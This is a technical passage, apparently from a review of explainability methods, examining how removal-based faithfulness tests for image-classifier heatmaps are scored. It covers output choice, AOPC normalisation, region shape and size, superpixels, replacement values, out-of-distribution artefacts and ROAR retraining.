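A full run can shrink the differences between heatmaps' scores. If the output reaches its lowest level after a tenth of the image is removed, the other nine tenths add the same low values for every heatmap. A gap of 0.20 in mean height over the first tenth then shrinks to 0.02 over the whole run. The order of the heatmaps stays the same, but erratic changes late in the run can more easily outweigh the smaller gap.

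Showing the score at several stopping points avoids having to choose one. Samek and colleagues did this by plotting AOPC against the number of steps. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) defines its score as the area above an accuracy curve up to a chosen fraction of changed pixels, which makes the stopping point an explicit part of the score. In the example, either approach would show that A leads for the first three removals and B leads afterwards.

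### Logit, probability or accuracy

In the tutorial by Montavon et al., f is the logit of the explained class. Brunke et al. and Blücher et al. track the softmax probability. *MambaLRP* tracks the logit of the predicted class. It compares its procedure to that of an earlier study, which instead tracked accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly.

These choices can contradict one another even for a very simple model. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, construct a linear classifier with three classes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both equal 1. The logits are

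- 2x₁ + x₂ for class 1,
- √6·x₁ for class 2,
- √5·x₁ for class 3.

The inputs contribute exactly 2 and 1 to the logit of class 1, so a correct heatmap for that logit ranks x₁ first. Wang and Wang compare the logits and the predicted class after each possible removal. The probabilities in the table are calculated from their numbers.

| Input removed | Logit of class 1 | Probability of class 1 | Predicted class |
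|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.49 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 0.26 | 2 |

Removing x₁ lowers the logit of class 1 the most, as the heatmap predicts. But x₁ also supports the other two classes, and removing it lowers their logits even more, so class 1 still ranks first. Removing x₂ lowers the logit of class 1 by only one point, but this is enough to put class 2 ahead. A test based on accuracy would therefore give the better score to the heatmap with the wrong order. Wang and Wang conclude that the test should track the class score.

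The softmax probability has the same problem in this example, since it rises when x₁ disappears. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call an input like x₁ a weak positive contributor. Such an input raises the logit of its class but lowers the probability, because it helps the rival classes more. Their condition is

1 < exp(c) < E[exp(c′)],

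where c is the input's contribution to the logit of the class, c′ is its contribution to the logit of a rival class, and E is an average over the rivals, weighted by their probabilities. For x₁, exp(c) is about 7.4. The values for the two rivals are about 11.6 and 9.4, so the condition holds whatever the weights are.

The probability can still be a useful output to track, since it reflects how the network scored one class relative to the others, and a person may want to know why one class scored higher. It is a mistake, though, to explain the logit and then test the heatmap on the probability, or the reverse. This mismatch is hard to avoid in a comparison of attribution methods that explain different outputs.

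Accuracy has another weakness when used to judge a heatmap on a single image. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the prediction stays correct and accuracy doesn't change, but a further fall to 0.49 can make the prediction wrong. The accuracy curve is therefore informative only when averaged over many images.

### Starting confidence and the average over images

The tracked output also determines how much each image affects the average score. When that output is a probability, an image's AOPC cannot exceed its starting value, so the average depends mainly on images the network classifies with confidence.

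This can change the ranking of two attribution methods. Suppose the model's output starts at 0.95 for one image and 0.30 for another. Method P lowers the output by an average of 80% on the first image and 40% on the second, while method Q lowers it by 65% and 80%. P's AOPC is 0.76 on the first image and 0.12 on the second, or 0.44 on average. Q's is about 0.62 and 0.24, or 0.43 on average. P ranks higher by AOPC, although its average percentage fall is 60% and Q's is 72.5%.

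Dividing each image's curve by its starting value would give the images equal weight. Cai and colleagues mention having earlier normalised AOPC to make it less sensitive to the original confidence. Division works less well for logits because they have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a fall of 5 is then a smaller share of the starting value. Without normalisation, images with large falls in their logits can dominate the average, since a logit has no upper limit.

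Accuracy removes this kind of weighting because every correctly classified image starts at 1. The top class's lead over the second-best class matters instead. If the two are nearly tied, the prediction may change after the first removal, even if the heatmap is poor.

### What normalised AOPC corrects

A high starting output is only one reason some images and models allow higher scores than others. Edin and colleagues, who proposed rescaling AOPC between its lowest and highest possible values, show that the way a model combines its inputs also matters. Two of their toy models have four inputs, all equal to 1. The first adds 0.7 to its output if at least one of the first two inputs is present, and 0.3 if at least one of the last two is. The second adds 0.7 only if both of the first two inputs are present, and 0.3 only if both of the last two are.

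Both models start with an output of 1. In the first model, removing one input of an intact pair changes nothing, but in the second it removes the pair's whole contribution. AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second, depending on the order of removal. The worst order for the second model therefore scores higher than the best order for the first.

Normalised AOPC, or NAOPC, corrects this with the formula

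NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC).

The worst order now scores 0 and the best order scores 1 for either model. Since AOPC equals the starting output minus the mean height, the starting output cancels out:

NAOPC = (m_max − m) / (m_max − m_min),

where m_max and m_min are the largest and smallest mean heights that any removal order can produce. Normalising the mean height instead of AOPC would thus give the same information with the direction reversed. Multiplying all outputs for an image by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, also leaves NAOPC unchanged. This takes care of the arbitrary zero of the logits. It doesn't make logits and probabilities interchangeable, because the softmax function changes the shape of the curve.

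For a single image and network, normalisation cannot change the order of the heatmaps. It matters most when a study compares networks, and Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared unnormalised scores across networks. To measure the effect of normalisation, they tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five main sets of texts, removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked words first. They compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs change places.

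In nine of the ten comparisons, normalisation changed the ranking of the models more than the ranking of the attribution methods. The largest change was on a set of news articles, where the coefficient for the models was 0.25 when the highest-ranked words were removed first. The coefficients for the methods lay between 0.81 and 0.99. Edin and colleagues conclude that normalisation is unnecessary for comparing methods on a single model. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but coefficients below 1 mean that some methods changed rank. Normalising each text separately changes that text's weight in the average, as dividing by the starting confidence does.

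Differences between models remained after the correction. On a set of restaurant and business reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised score of 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another. Most attribution methods assume, for example, that inputs act independently. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model violates such assumptions, but they did not test this.

The main obstacle to using NAOPC on photographs is the number of network runs it needs. Computing ordinary AOPC over N regions takes about N runs. The approximate search for the limits builds up orders one region at a time and keeps only the B best partial orders at each stage, which takes about B·N² runs. Setting B to 5 was enough for most of the texts, but the news articles needed 1,000. Even with B = 5, a digit cut into 49 patches would need about 12,000 runs, and a photograph cut into 600 squares about 1.8 million.

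The upper limit comes from whichever order lowers the output fastest, including orders that exploit the network's reaction to strange images. Cai and colleagues cite later work by Wang and Wang showing that an order optimised for the score itself can change the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model works. A heatmap with an NAOPC of 0.6 may therefore be closer to the best possible explanation than its distance from the upper limit suggests.

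## Dividing the image into regions and ranking them

A heatmap gives scores to pixels, but a test that removes patches needs one score per patch. Testers combine the pixel scores in different ways, and the choice of rule can reverse the order of removal. The size and shape of the regions also affect some attribution methods more than others. Larger patches mainly help noisy heatmaps, because adding up many scores averages out the noise.

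### Sum, mean, maximum or centre

Samek and colleagues' definition of Region Perturbation leaves open how to combine pixel scores into a score for each region. Read literally, their formula ranks each square by the score of just one of its 81 pixels. Later tests are more explicit. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) adds up the scores in each square, while *IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) takes the mean. A tester could also use the maximum.

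The heatmap below has four regions of 3 by 3 pixels: A at the top left, B at the top right, C at the bottom left and D at the bottom right.

```
 0   0   0  |   2   2   2
 0   0   9  |   2   2   2
 0   0   0  |   2   2   2
------------+------------
 5  -5   5  |  -3  -3  -3
-5   6  -5  |  -3  -3  -3
 5  -5   5  |  -3  -3  -3
```

| Region | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Centre | Sum of absolute values |
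|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| C | 6 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 | 46 |
| D | −27 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 27 |

Ranking the regions by sum puts B ahead of A. Ranking them by maximum puts A first, because A contains one strong pixel. The centre rule doesn't count that pixel and puts C first. The sum and the mean give the same ranking here only because the regions are the same size.

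Suppose the network is linear and the heatmap is perfect, so that removing a region lowers the output by exactly the sum of its pixel scores. If the output starts at 50 and the run removes all four regions, AOPC is 16.8 when regions are ranked by their sum, 13.8 by their centre pixel and 12.6 by their maximum. Ranking by absolute values gives −2.4, because region D is then removed second, which raises the output by 27.

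The sum therefore suits heatmaps whose scores are shares of the output, as in LRP and Integrated Gradients. Gradients are not shares of the output, so their sum only roughly summarizes a region.

### Cancellation and absolute values

Region C contains strong positive and negative scores that nearly cancel when summed. A sum near zero is correct for a method like LRP, since the region holds about as much evidence against the class as for it. But summing gradients can make the ranking useless. The sign of a gradient shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output, and it can change from one pixel to the next, so a region to which the network is very sensitive may still have a sum close to zero.

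Cancellation within tiles probably explains a result in Schulz and colleagues. They removed square tiles from ImageNet photographs, once with the most relevant first and once with the least relevant first, and used the area between the two curves as the score. A random order gets 0, and higher is better. With 8 by 8 pixel tiles and a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the method they call "Gradient" scored 0.002 and the one they call "Saliency" scored 0.287. Both use the same derivatives, but saliency maps as Simonyan and colleagues defined them keep only the magnitude, so the values in a tile cannot cancel. Schulz and colleagues do not discuss the gap.

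Colour images raise the same problem before any region is added up, because each pixel has three channel scores to combine. If this step removes the signs, scores can't cancel when a tester later adds up a region. In the 2015 experiment, Samek and colleagues took a norm over the channels, which removes the signs, for gradient sensitivity and deconvolution. For LRP, they added up the channels, which keeps the signs. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, added up the channels for ImageNet. For a set of artificial scenes, they summed the squares of the positive scores and tried a maximum as an alternative.

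Rieger and Hansen describe a region's score as its mean importance, but their formula uses a norm that adds up absolute values. The two are the same in their ImageNet experiments because they kept only positive evidence. They report that discarding the negative scores made a negligible difference. But someone who applies the formula to a signed LRP heatmap would remove regions like D in the example early, because they contain strong evidence against the class.

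### Scattered pixels are not a region

Many tests remove a batch of top-ranked pixels in each step without requiring them to be neighbours. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) calls such a test "Deletion" and credits it to the 2015 paper on Region Perturbation. It stops after about 15% of the pixels to match the original paper, but ranks and masks individual pixels. *Saliency-R1* (2026) also removes the most salient pixels and reports the result at 5%, 15% and 30% of the image. *Learn to Rank* describes removing "regions" but measures progress in perturbed pixels. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists pixel flipping, Region Perturbation and the superpixel test IROF as versions of one metric.

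The procedures can remove very different areas for the same heatmap. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 15% is about 7,500 pixels. On a smooth Grad-CAM map, the top 7,500 usually form one or two solid patches, so a batch test hardly differs from a region test, but on a gradient map they may be thousands of separate specks. In a batch test, the heatmap therefore determines the shape of the removed areas as well as their location, whereas a test with fixed squares removes the same shapes for every heatmap.

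It's hard to predict which explanation methods will do better when a test removes regions instead of single pixels. Gevaert and colleagues note that removing single pixels takes away little information if the surrounding pixels remain. But scattered changes can also disrupt the network, as with the mountain dog in the 2020 review. Gevaert and colleagues expect that a method good at finding a few disruptive pixels could do well on their pixel test and poorly on a region test, and that a method good at finding important areas could do the opposite.

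Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, which compares Grad-CAM heatmaps for two brain-tumour classifiers. One was also trained to make its heatmaps follow the image when it is flipped or cropped. The ordinary network did better on pixel deletion, with an area of 0.36 against 0.41 (lower is better), but both networks scored 0.57 in a test with 70 superpixels. The evidence is weak because the deletion scores varied by about 0.07 between parts of the data, and the comparison is between networks rather than attribution methods.

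### How patch size changes the result

Large patches save computing time because there are fewer to remove, and each removal takes one network run. A 224 by 224 image contains 784 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, 256 of 14 by 14 or 49 of 32 by 32. Large patches also make the curve coarser. With 49 patches, each step removes about 2% of the image, and a heatmap that highlights a dog's eye may produce the same patch ranking as one that highlights the whole head.

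Larger patches also change what the test measures, because summing the scores in each patch smooths the heatmap before the ranking starts. Suppose that in a noisy gradient map every object pixel has a true score of 1 and every background pixel a true score of 0, and that the method adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. A single object pixel outranks a single background pixel only 56% of the time. Summing over 8 by 8 pixels multiplies the true difference by 64 but the typical error by only 8, since independent errors partly cancel. An object patch therefore outranks a background patch 87% of the time, rising to 98% with 14 by 14 pixels. Ranking 8 by 8 patches by their maximum score would do much worse, at a little over 60%, because the maximum picks out the largest errors.

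Grad-CAM maps have little of this noise to remove. On VGG, each cell of the coarse Grad-CAM grid covers about 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph. Scores barely vary within an 8 by 8 patch, so ranking patches by their sum, mean, maximum or centre score gives nearly the same order. Once the patches are larger than the cells, summing starts to blur the map's detail.

The results of Schulz and colleagues mostly fit this account. They tested both tile sizes on the full ImageNet validation set. In the table, guided Grad-CAM is the product of Grad-CAM and the much finer guided backpropagation map. The per-sample bottleneck is Schulz and colleagues' own method. It adds noise inside the network to find the areas whose information the network needs, and smooths the result.

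| Attribution method | ResNet-50, 8×8 | ResNet-50, 14×14 | VGG-16, 8×8 | VGG-16, 14×14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.287 | 0.305 | 0.326 | 0.362 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 |
| Per-sample bottleneck | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.583 |

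Larger tiles raised the scores of the fine-grained gradient maps by 0.012 to 0.036. The smoother maps changed less, with Grad-CAM gaining 0.005 and 0.007 and the bottleneck almost nothing, so larger tiles do not raise all scores equally. A second version of the bottleneck was an exception on VGG-16, where it rose from 0.490 to 0.536 and overtook Grad-CAM, but its score did not change on ResNet-50.

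The top two methods for ResNet-50 also swapped places, with guided Grad-CAM ahead at the larger size. The plain saliency map was far behind at both sizes. Going from 8 to 14 pixels mostly reorders methods with similar scores, though a wider range of sizes might change the ranking more. A tester who tries several sizes could also pick a favourable one.

Patch size affects how well a test can separate methods. Schulz and colleagues also ran Sensitivity-n, a related test that removes random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the logit with the sum of the removed scores. With single pixels, all methods scored in the lowest tenth of the scale and were hard to tell apart. With tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, scores reached about 30% of the scale. The single-pixel scores were probably low because thousands of randomly scattered pixels contain roughly the same mixture of object and background each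 time, which leaves little variation for the heatmap to predict.

### Where the grid lines fall

A fixed grid is simple and gives every heatmap the same regions, but its position is arbitrary. Suppose a heatmap marks a spot of 8 by 8 pixels with a score of 1 each. If the spot coincides with a tile, the tile's sum is 64. If the grid moves by 4 pixels in both directions, the spot is split across four tiles with a sum of 16 each, and an unrelated tile with a sum of 20 is removed before them. Removing the whole spot then takes four steps instead of one and destroys 256 pixels instead of 64. The same problem occurs along the edge of an object, where tiles contain both object and background. A tester could check for this by repeating the run with a shifted grid.

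A result from Schulz and colleagues suggests that it matters whether the tiles align with the patches used to make the heatmap. They tested heatmaps made by covering one 8 by 8 pixel patch at a time. On ResNet-50, these scored 0.162 with tiles of the same size but only 0.130 with 14 by 14 pixel tiles, although almost every other method did as well or better with the larger tiles. The mismatch between the two grids is a plausible cause, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

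The general definition of Region Perturbation allows overlapping windows, which can be centred on any pixel instead of following a fixed grid. But overlap makes the steps unequal. Two windows of 9 by 9 pixels whose centres are one pixel apart share 72 of their 81 pixels, so the second removal changes only 9 new ones. The highest-scoring locations on a smooth heatmap are usually close together, so many steps would remove nearly the same area. With a noisy heatmap, the same number of steps would remove more of the image. Samek and colleagues used squares that do not overlap, which avoids this bias.

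### Superpixels and IROF

Superpixels are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes SLIC, the most common algorithm for making them. SLIC spreads a chosen number of cluster centres evenly over the image. It then assigns each pixel to the centre closest in colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats these two steps. The resulting regions tend to follow the edges of objects, so removing one seldom removes parts of both an object and the background.

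Rieger and Hansen built their test, IROF (Iterative Removal of Features), on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels with SLIC. Rieger and Hansen chose 300, without a systematic search.
2. Rank the superpixels by their mean heatmap score.
3. Replace them one after another with the average colour of the dataset, and record the probability of the class each time.
4. Divide the curve by its starting value, take the area over it, and average over the images.

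As a formula,

IROF = (1/N) · Σ_n AOC( F(X_n^l) / F(X_n^0) ), l = 0, …, L,

where N is the number of images, F the class score, X_n^l the image n after l removals and AOC the area over the curve. Apart from the regions, the main difference from AOPC is the division by the starting output.

Because IROF ranks superpixels by their mean score, it can remove a small region before a larger one that contributes more to the output. Suppose one superpixel has 400 pixels with an average score of 1 and another has 50 pixels with an average of 3. IROF removes the small one first, although in a linear network the large one contributes 400 to the output and the small one only 150. Ranking by the sum would give a steeper curve, since IROF counts each superpixel as one step. Ranking by the mean would be better if the horizontal axis showed the removed area. SLIC produces regions of fairly similar size,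 which limits the problem.

Rieger and Hansen argue that their test is more sensitive than earlier tests. They removed the top 10% of the image according to a heatmap and compared the result with random removal. They then computed a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the heatmap were no better than chance. The table shows the results for gradient heatmaps on 40 images and Grad-CAM on 50.

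| What the test removes | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels, replaced by mean colour | 0.000004 | 0.000000002 |
| Superpixels, replaced by black | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| Squares | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Single pixels, replaced by mean colour | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Single pixels, replaced by black | 0.06 | 0.09 (worse than random) |

Superpixels filled with the mean colour clearly did best. But when filled with black, superpixels did worse than squares for the gradient heatmaps, so the advantage does not come from the shape alone. The paper is also unclear about how the squares were filled, because it says they received the mean colour but then attributes part of IROF's success to avoiding noise.

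A low p-value shows that a heatmap scores differently from a random order, but not that the heatmap is faithful. Rieger and Hansen's control illustrates this by scoring the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. On ResNet-50, a random order got 65.5, the edge detector 75.6, the gradient 76.2 and Grad-CAM 78.5. The edge detector's lead over the random order was thus more than three quarters of Grad-CAM's. On photographs of skin lesions, the edge detector beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Objects probably have more edges than their backgrounds, so averaging an edge map over superpixels gives a fair guess at where the object is.

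Later studies have used IROF with quite different regions. Gevaert and colleagues divide the image into about 100 superpixels and report the average logit without dividing by the starting value, so a lower score is better in their version. Akter and colleagues use 70 superpixels, each with about the area of a 46 by 46 pixel square, since their images are larger. *Relational Local Explanations* (2022) adopts IROF because a single pixel has minimal influence, which is a reason to use regions but not superpixels in particular.

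There are also many algorithms to choose from. *SUPERVISE* (2026) compares 31 ways of making superpixels, at sizes from roughly 15 by 15 to 40 by 40 pixels. Rieger and Hansen tried one alternative to SLIC and got similar results. They suspected that the choice does not matter much, but called for a more thorough study. Blücher and colleagues provide some support by removing regions from photographs in random order and varying one choice at a time. The middle half of their results for the average height of the curve spanned 0.074 when they varied the number of regions between 10 and 500, but only 0.037 when they switched between squares, SLIC and segments from a network that outlines whole objects. These figures are for random removal only, so the shape of the regions could still change the ranking of attribution methods.

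Following object boundaries also has disadvantages. If a superpixel matches the outline of a bird's head, filling it with one colour leaves a head-shaped patch, and the network may still recognise the shape. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) points out that filling each superpixel with its own average colour may leave a segment of uniform colour practically unchanged, especially in the background or in out-of-focus areas. IROF instead uses the dataset's average colour, which avoids this problem except where a region already has that colour.

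Any single segmentation is still somewhat arbitrary. *PAMI* (2023), an attribution method that shows the network one superpixel at a time, averages its heatmaps over several segmentation algorithms. A removal test could average its scores in the same way, but this would require more network runs.

### The token grid of vision transformers

Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer has an obvious unit to remove, because it cuts the image into a grid of square patches. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes as a unit. The common ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 by 14 tokens. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) masks these patches instead of individual pixels because its attribution methods produce one score per patch.

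If the test grid doesn't line up with the model's tokens, removing one tile can damage several tokens at once. For example, when the tiles are 14 by 14 pixels and the tokens are 16 by 16, only 16 of the 256 tiles lie within a single token. Each of the other 240 covers parts of two or four tokens, and no single step removes a whole token.

Tokens also allow a cleaner removal, since the tester can exclude them from the computation instead of painting over them. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared the two methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They converted each heatmap to one score per patch and removed the patches in order of score. When they painted the patches black, the area under the curve was nearly the same for Grad-CAM (0.347) as for a random order (0.355). When they blocked the tokens inside the network, the gap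 was much wider, with 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for the random order. The study covers only one model, which had an accuracy of 57%.

In video, the natural region can also extend over time. *READ* (2026) ranks whole frames, patches within a frame, or all patches across all frames, and either replaces the removed regions with the clip's average or drops their tokens. In both still images and video, the token grid matches the network's input units more closely than the outlines of objects. A patch on the edge of a tumour contains both tumour and healthy tissue, and detail finer than the grid does not improve a heatmap's score.

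## Replacing the content of a region

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing a region means replacing it with other values. Every replacement leaves some information behind or adds unnatural content. The output may therefore fall because the image no longer resembles the training data, and the outline of the replaced area may reveal the class. Some remedies train the network on damaged images, so they test a different network. Others keep the original network and make the replacement less conspicuous. When researchers repeat a comparison with a second replacement, large differences between attribution methods usually remain, but small ones often disappear.

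### Black, mean colour, noise, blur and inpainting

Most replacements fit one formula. Let M be a mask that is 1 for removed pixels and 0 for all others, and let A be an alternative image of the same size. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · A,

multiplied pixel by pixel. A can be a black image, an image in a single mean colour, random noise or a blurred copy of x. With inpainting, an algorithm generates A to fit the pixels that remain.

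Painting a region black destroys everything in it and leaves a hard edge against a bright background, but has no effect where the image is already black. In an image of a white 3 on a black background, the blank area to the left of the 3 is evidence against an 8, as Bach and colleagues found. Painting that area black leaves the image and the output unchanged, so a heatmap that correctly ranks it near the top gets a worse score.

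The same can happen in industrial images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tests heatmaps on maps of silicon wafers, where each pixel is black background, a working chip or a defective chip. Blackening a chip makes it look as if the wafer had no chip there, while blackening the background changes nothing.

Filling the region with the mean colour of the dataset also destroys the content, but the fill usually contrasts less with its surroundings. Papers often call this fill "zero" because many networks first subtract the mean from their input. A zero after this subtraction is the mean colour, whereas a zero before it is black.

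In 2015, Samek and colleagues chose uniform noise to avoid relying on one specialised replacement. The noise almost never matches the original content, but it adds sharp contrasts throughout the region as well as at its border.

Blur keeps the coarse colours and causes only faint edges. How much it removes depends on its width σ, the standard deviation of the blurring filter in pixels. *MambaLIFT* reports how far the logit of the predicted class falls, on average over 1,000 photographs, when a replacement covers the whole image:

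| Replacement | Average fall in logit |
|---|---|
| Black | 8.93 |
| White | 8.98 |
| Mean colour | 8.94 |
| Uniform noise | 8.95 |
| Blur, σ = 5 | 5.28 |
| Blur, σ = 10 | 7.76 |
| Blur, σ = 20 | 8.53 |

The first four end at nearly the same logit, so any differences between their perturbation curves must arise while the image is only partly covered. The narrowest blur lowers the logit by only 59% as much as the mean colour does. A wider blur removes more, but *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* points out that it also adds more artefacts, until the result resembles a single flat colour. Its experiments use σ = 14, a width at which the network no longer classifies completely blurred photographs correctly.

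Inpainting can hide the edges almost completely, but it may also restore the evidence that was removed. An algorithm that fills in a dog's missing ear from the rest of the dog will probably draw another ear. Wang and Wang note that nobody has proved that any replacement is free of information.

### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar image

The main objection to removal tests, which Sundararajan and colleagues also raised, is that the output may fall only because the image is unfamiliar. Machine learning relies on test data resembling the training data, and a photograph with regions painted over is an out-of-distribution input.

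Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on photographs with pixels replaced in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels was enough to classify most photographs, so the first network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

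The result does not show that unfamiliarity distorts every comparison equally. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods* tries to bound this distortion. Let F be the area above the accuracy curve when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, and U the same area when the lowest-ranked are removed first. The paper assumes that each area is the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts. It then repeats both runs with masks from other, randomly chosen images to get the areas Fˢ and Uˢ.

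A borrowed mask contains no useful information about where the evidence lies, so the information parts should cancel in Fˢ − Uˢ. What remains is the difference between the artefact parts. Since the artefact part of U cannot be larger than U, the artefact part of F is at most

δ = U + Fˢ − Uˢ.

The part of F due to lost information therefore lies between F − δ and F. The table gives these ranges for blurring up to 20% of the pixels, with all values multiplied by 100. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, and its squared version averages the squares of those maps.

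| Ranking | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Plain gradient | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Random | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The ranges do not overlap, so artefacts could not have changed this ranking if the assumptions hold. The weak assumption is that a borrowed mask causes artefacts of the same strength as the image's own mask. A gradient map selects the pixels to which the network is most sensitive in one image, and this match is lost when the mask is applied to another. Artefacts could therefore affect gradient methods by more than δ.

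### Square regions and scattered pixels

Square regions reduce the problem because they add fewer artificial edges than scattered pixels do. A square of 9 by 9 pixels has an outline of 36 pixel sides. If the same 81 pixels are scattered so that none touch, their outlines add up to 324.

Wang and Wang showed the effect of scattering by including a random order when they compared six attribution methods on ImageNet. They removed single pixels and tried replacing them with zeros and with random noise. At first, the random order lowered the class score faster than the heatmaps did, but this advantage shrank as they removed more pixels. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, whose highest-ranked pixels are isolated like those in a random order, always beat Grad-CAM and the other two methods, which select adjacent pixels.

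In a second experiment, Wang and Wang separated the effect of the pixels' location from the effect of their scattering as far as possible. They took the N pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, with N between 15,000 and 30,000 out of 50,176, and removed them in random order. This lowered the score more than removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order or in random order over the whole image. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was greatest after about half of the N pixels were removed, and disappeared once all of them were.

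One would expect this pattern if edges matter. When a share p of the pixels in an area is missing at random, a share 2p(1 − p) of neighbouring pairs have one missing and one intact pixel, and this share is largest when p is one half. The mixed order used less of the heatmap's information than the Grad-CAM order but got a better score, so both scattering and good location improved the score.

Scattering still has some effect in Region Perturbation. In the 2015 experiments, the outlines of the 100 squares in a run total 3,600 pixel sides if no squares touch, but only 360 if they form a single block. A smooth heatmap that selects one compact area therefore creates fewer edges than a noisy heatmap or a random order. The squares also still look unnatural in the photograph, so they reduce the out-of-distribution problem without solving it.

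### ROAR: retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement counts as uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
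4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the process for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

If a heatmap is good, the new network's accuracy should fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs. They trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order on every collection and at every level of removal. They were also no better than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help, but squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy maps, did far better than random. In Hooker and colleagues' examples, these two methods seem to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels spread over the image.

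Hooker and colleagues illustrate their case for retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 inputs, only four of which contain the signal that determines the label. They removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, which they consider the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, so this ranking scored well. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they began removing the informative inputs.

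But the dataset's formula also shows a weakness of ROAR. All 16 inputs contain a shared disturbance, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative inputs to estimate it and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore did use those 12 inputs, and a faithful explanation should give them some importance, even though the retrained model could manage without them. ROAR measures whether the remaining inputs are enough to learn the task, not which inputs a particular model used.

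Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps. They still consider a fall in accuracy good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, the removed pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may contain the same information. Measuring accuracy at several levels of removal helps detect this duplication, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is removed.

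### How the shape of a hole reveals the class

Retraining creates a second problem, because the new network can learn from the grey patches that replace the removed regions. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good heatmap highlights the object, so a grey patch replaces it, and the retrained network can use the patch's position to give the right answer. Accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap gets a bad score.

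Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested how much class information the masks contain. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which show where pixels were removed but not the colour of any pixel. With masks from one attribution method, a version of SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

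Their analysis uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term offsets the second if the mask is hard to recognise in the altered image. When the replaced pixels have a fixed colour, the mask is easy to recognise, and a small network trained to find those pixels made almost no errors. The last term is then close to zero and barely offsets the second.

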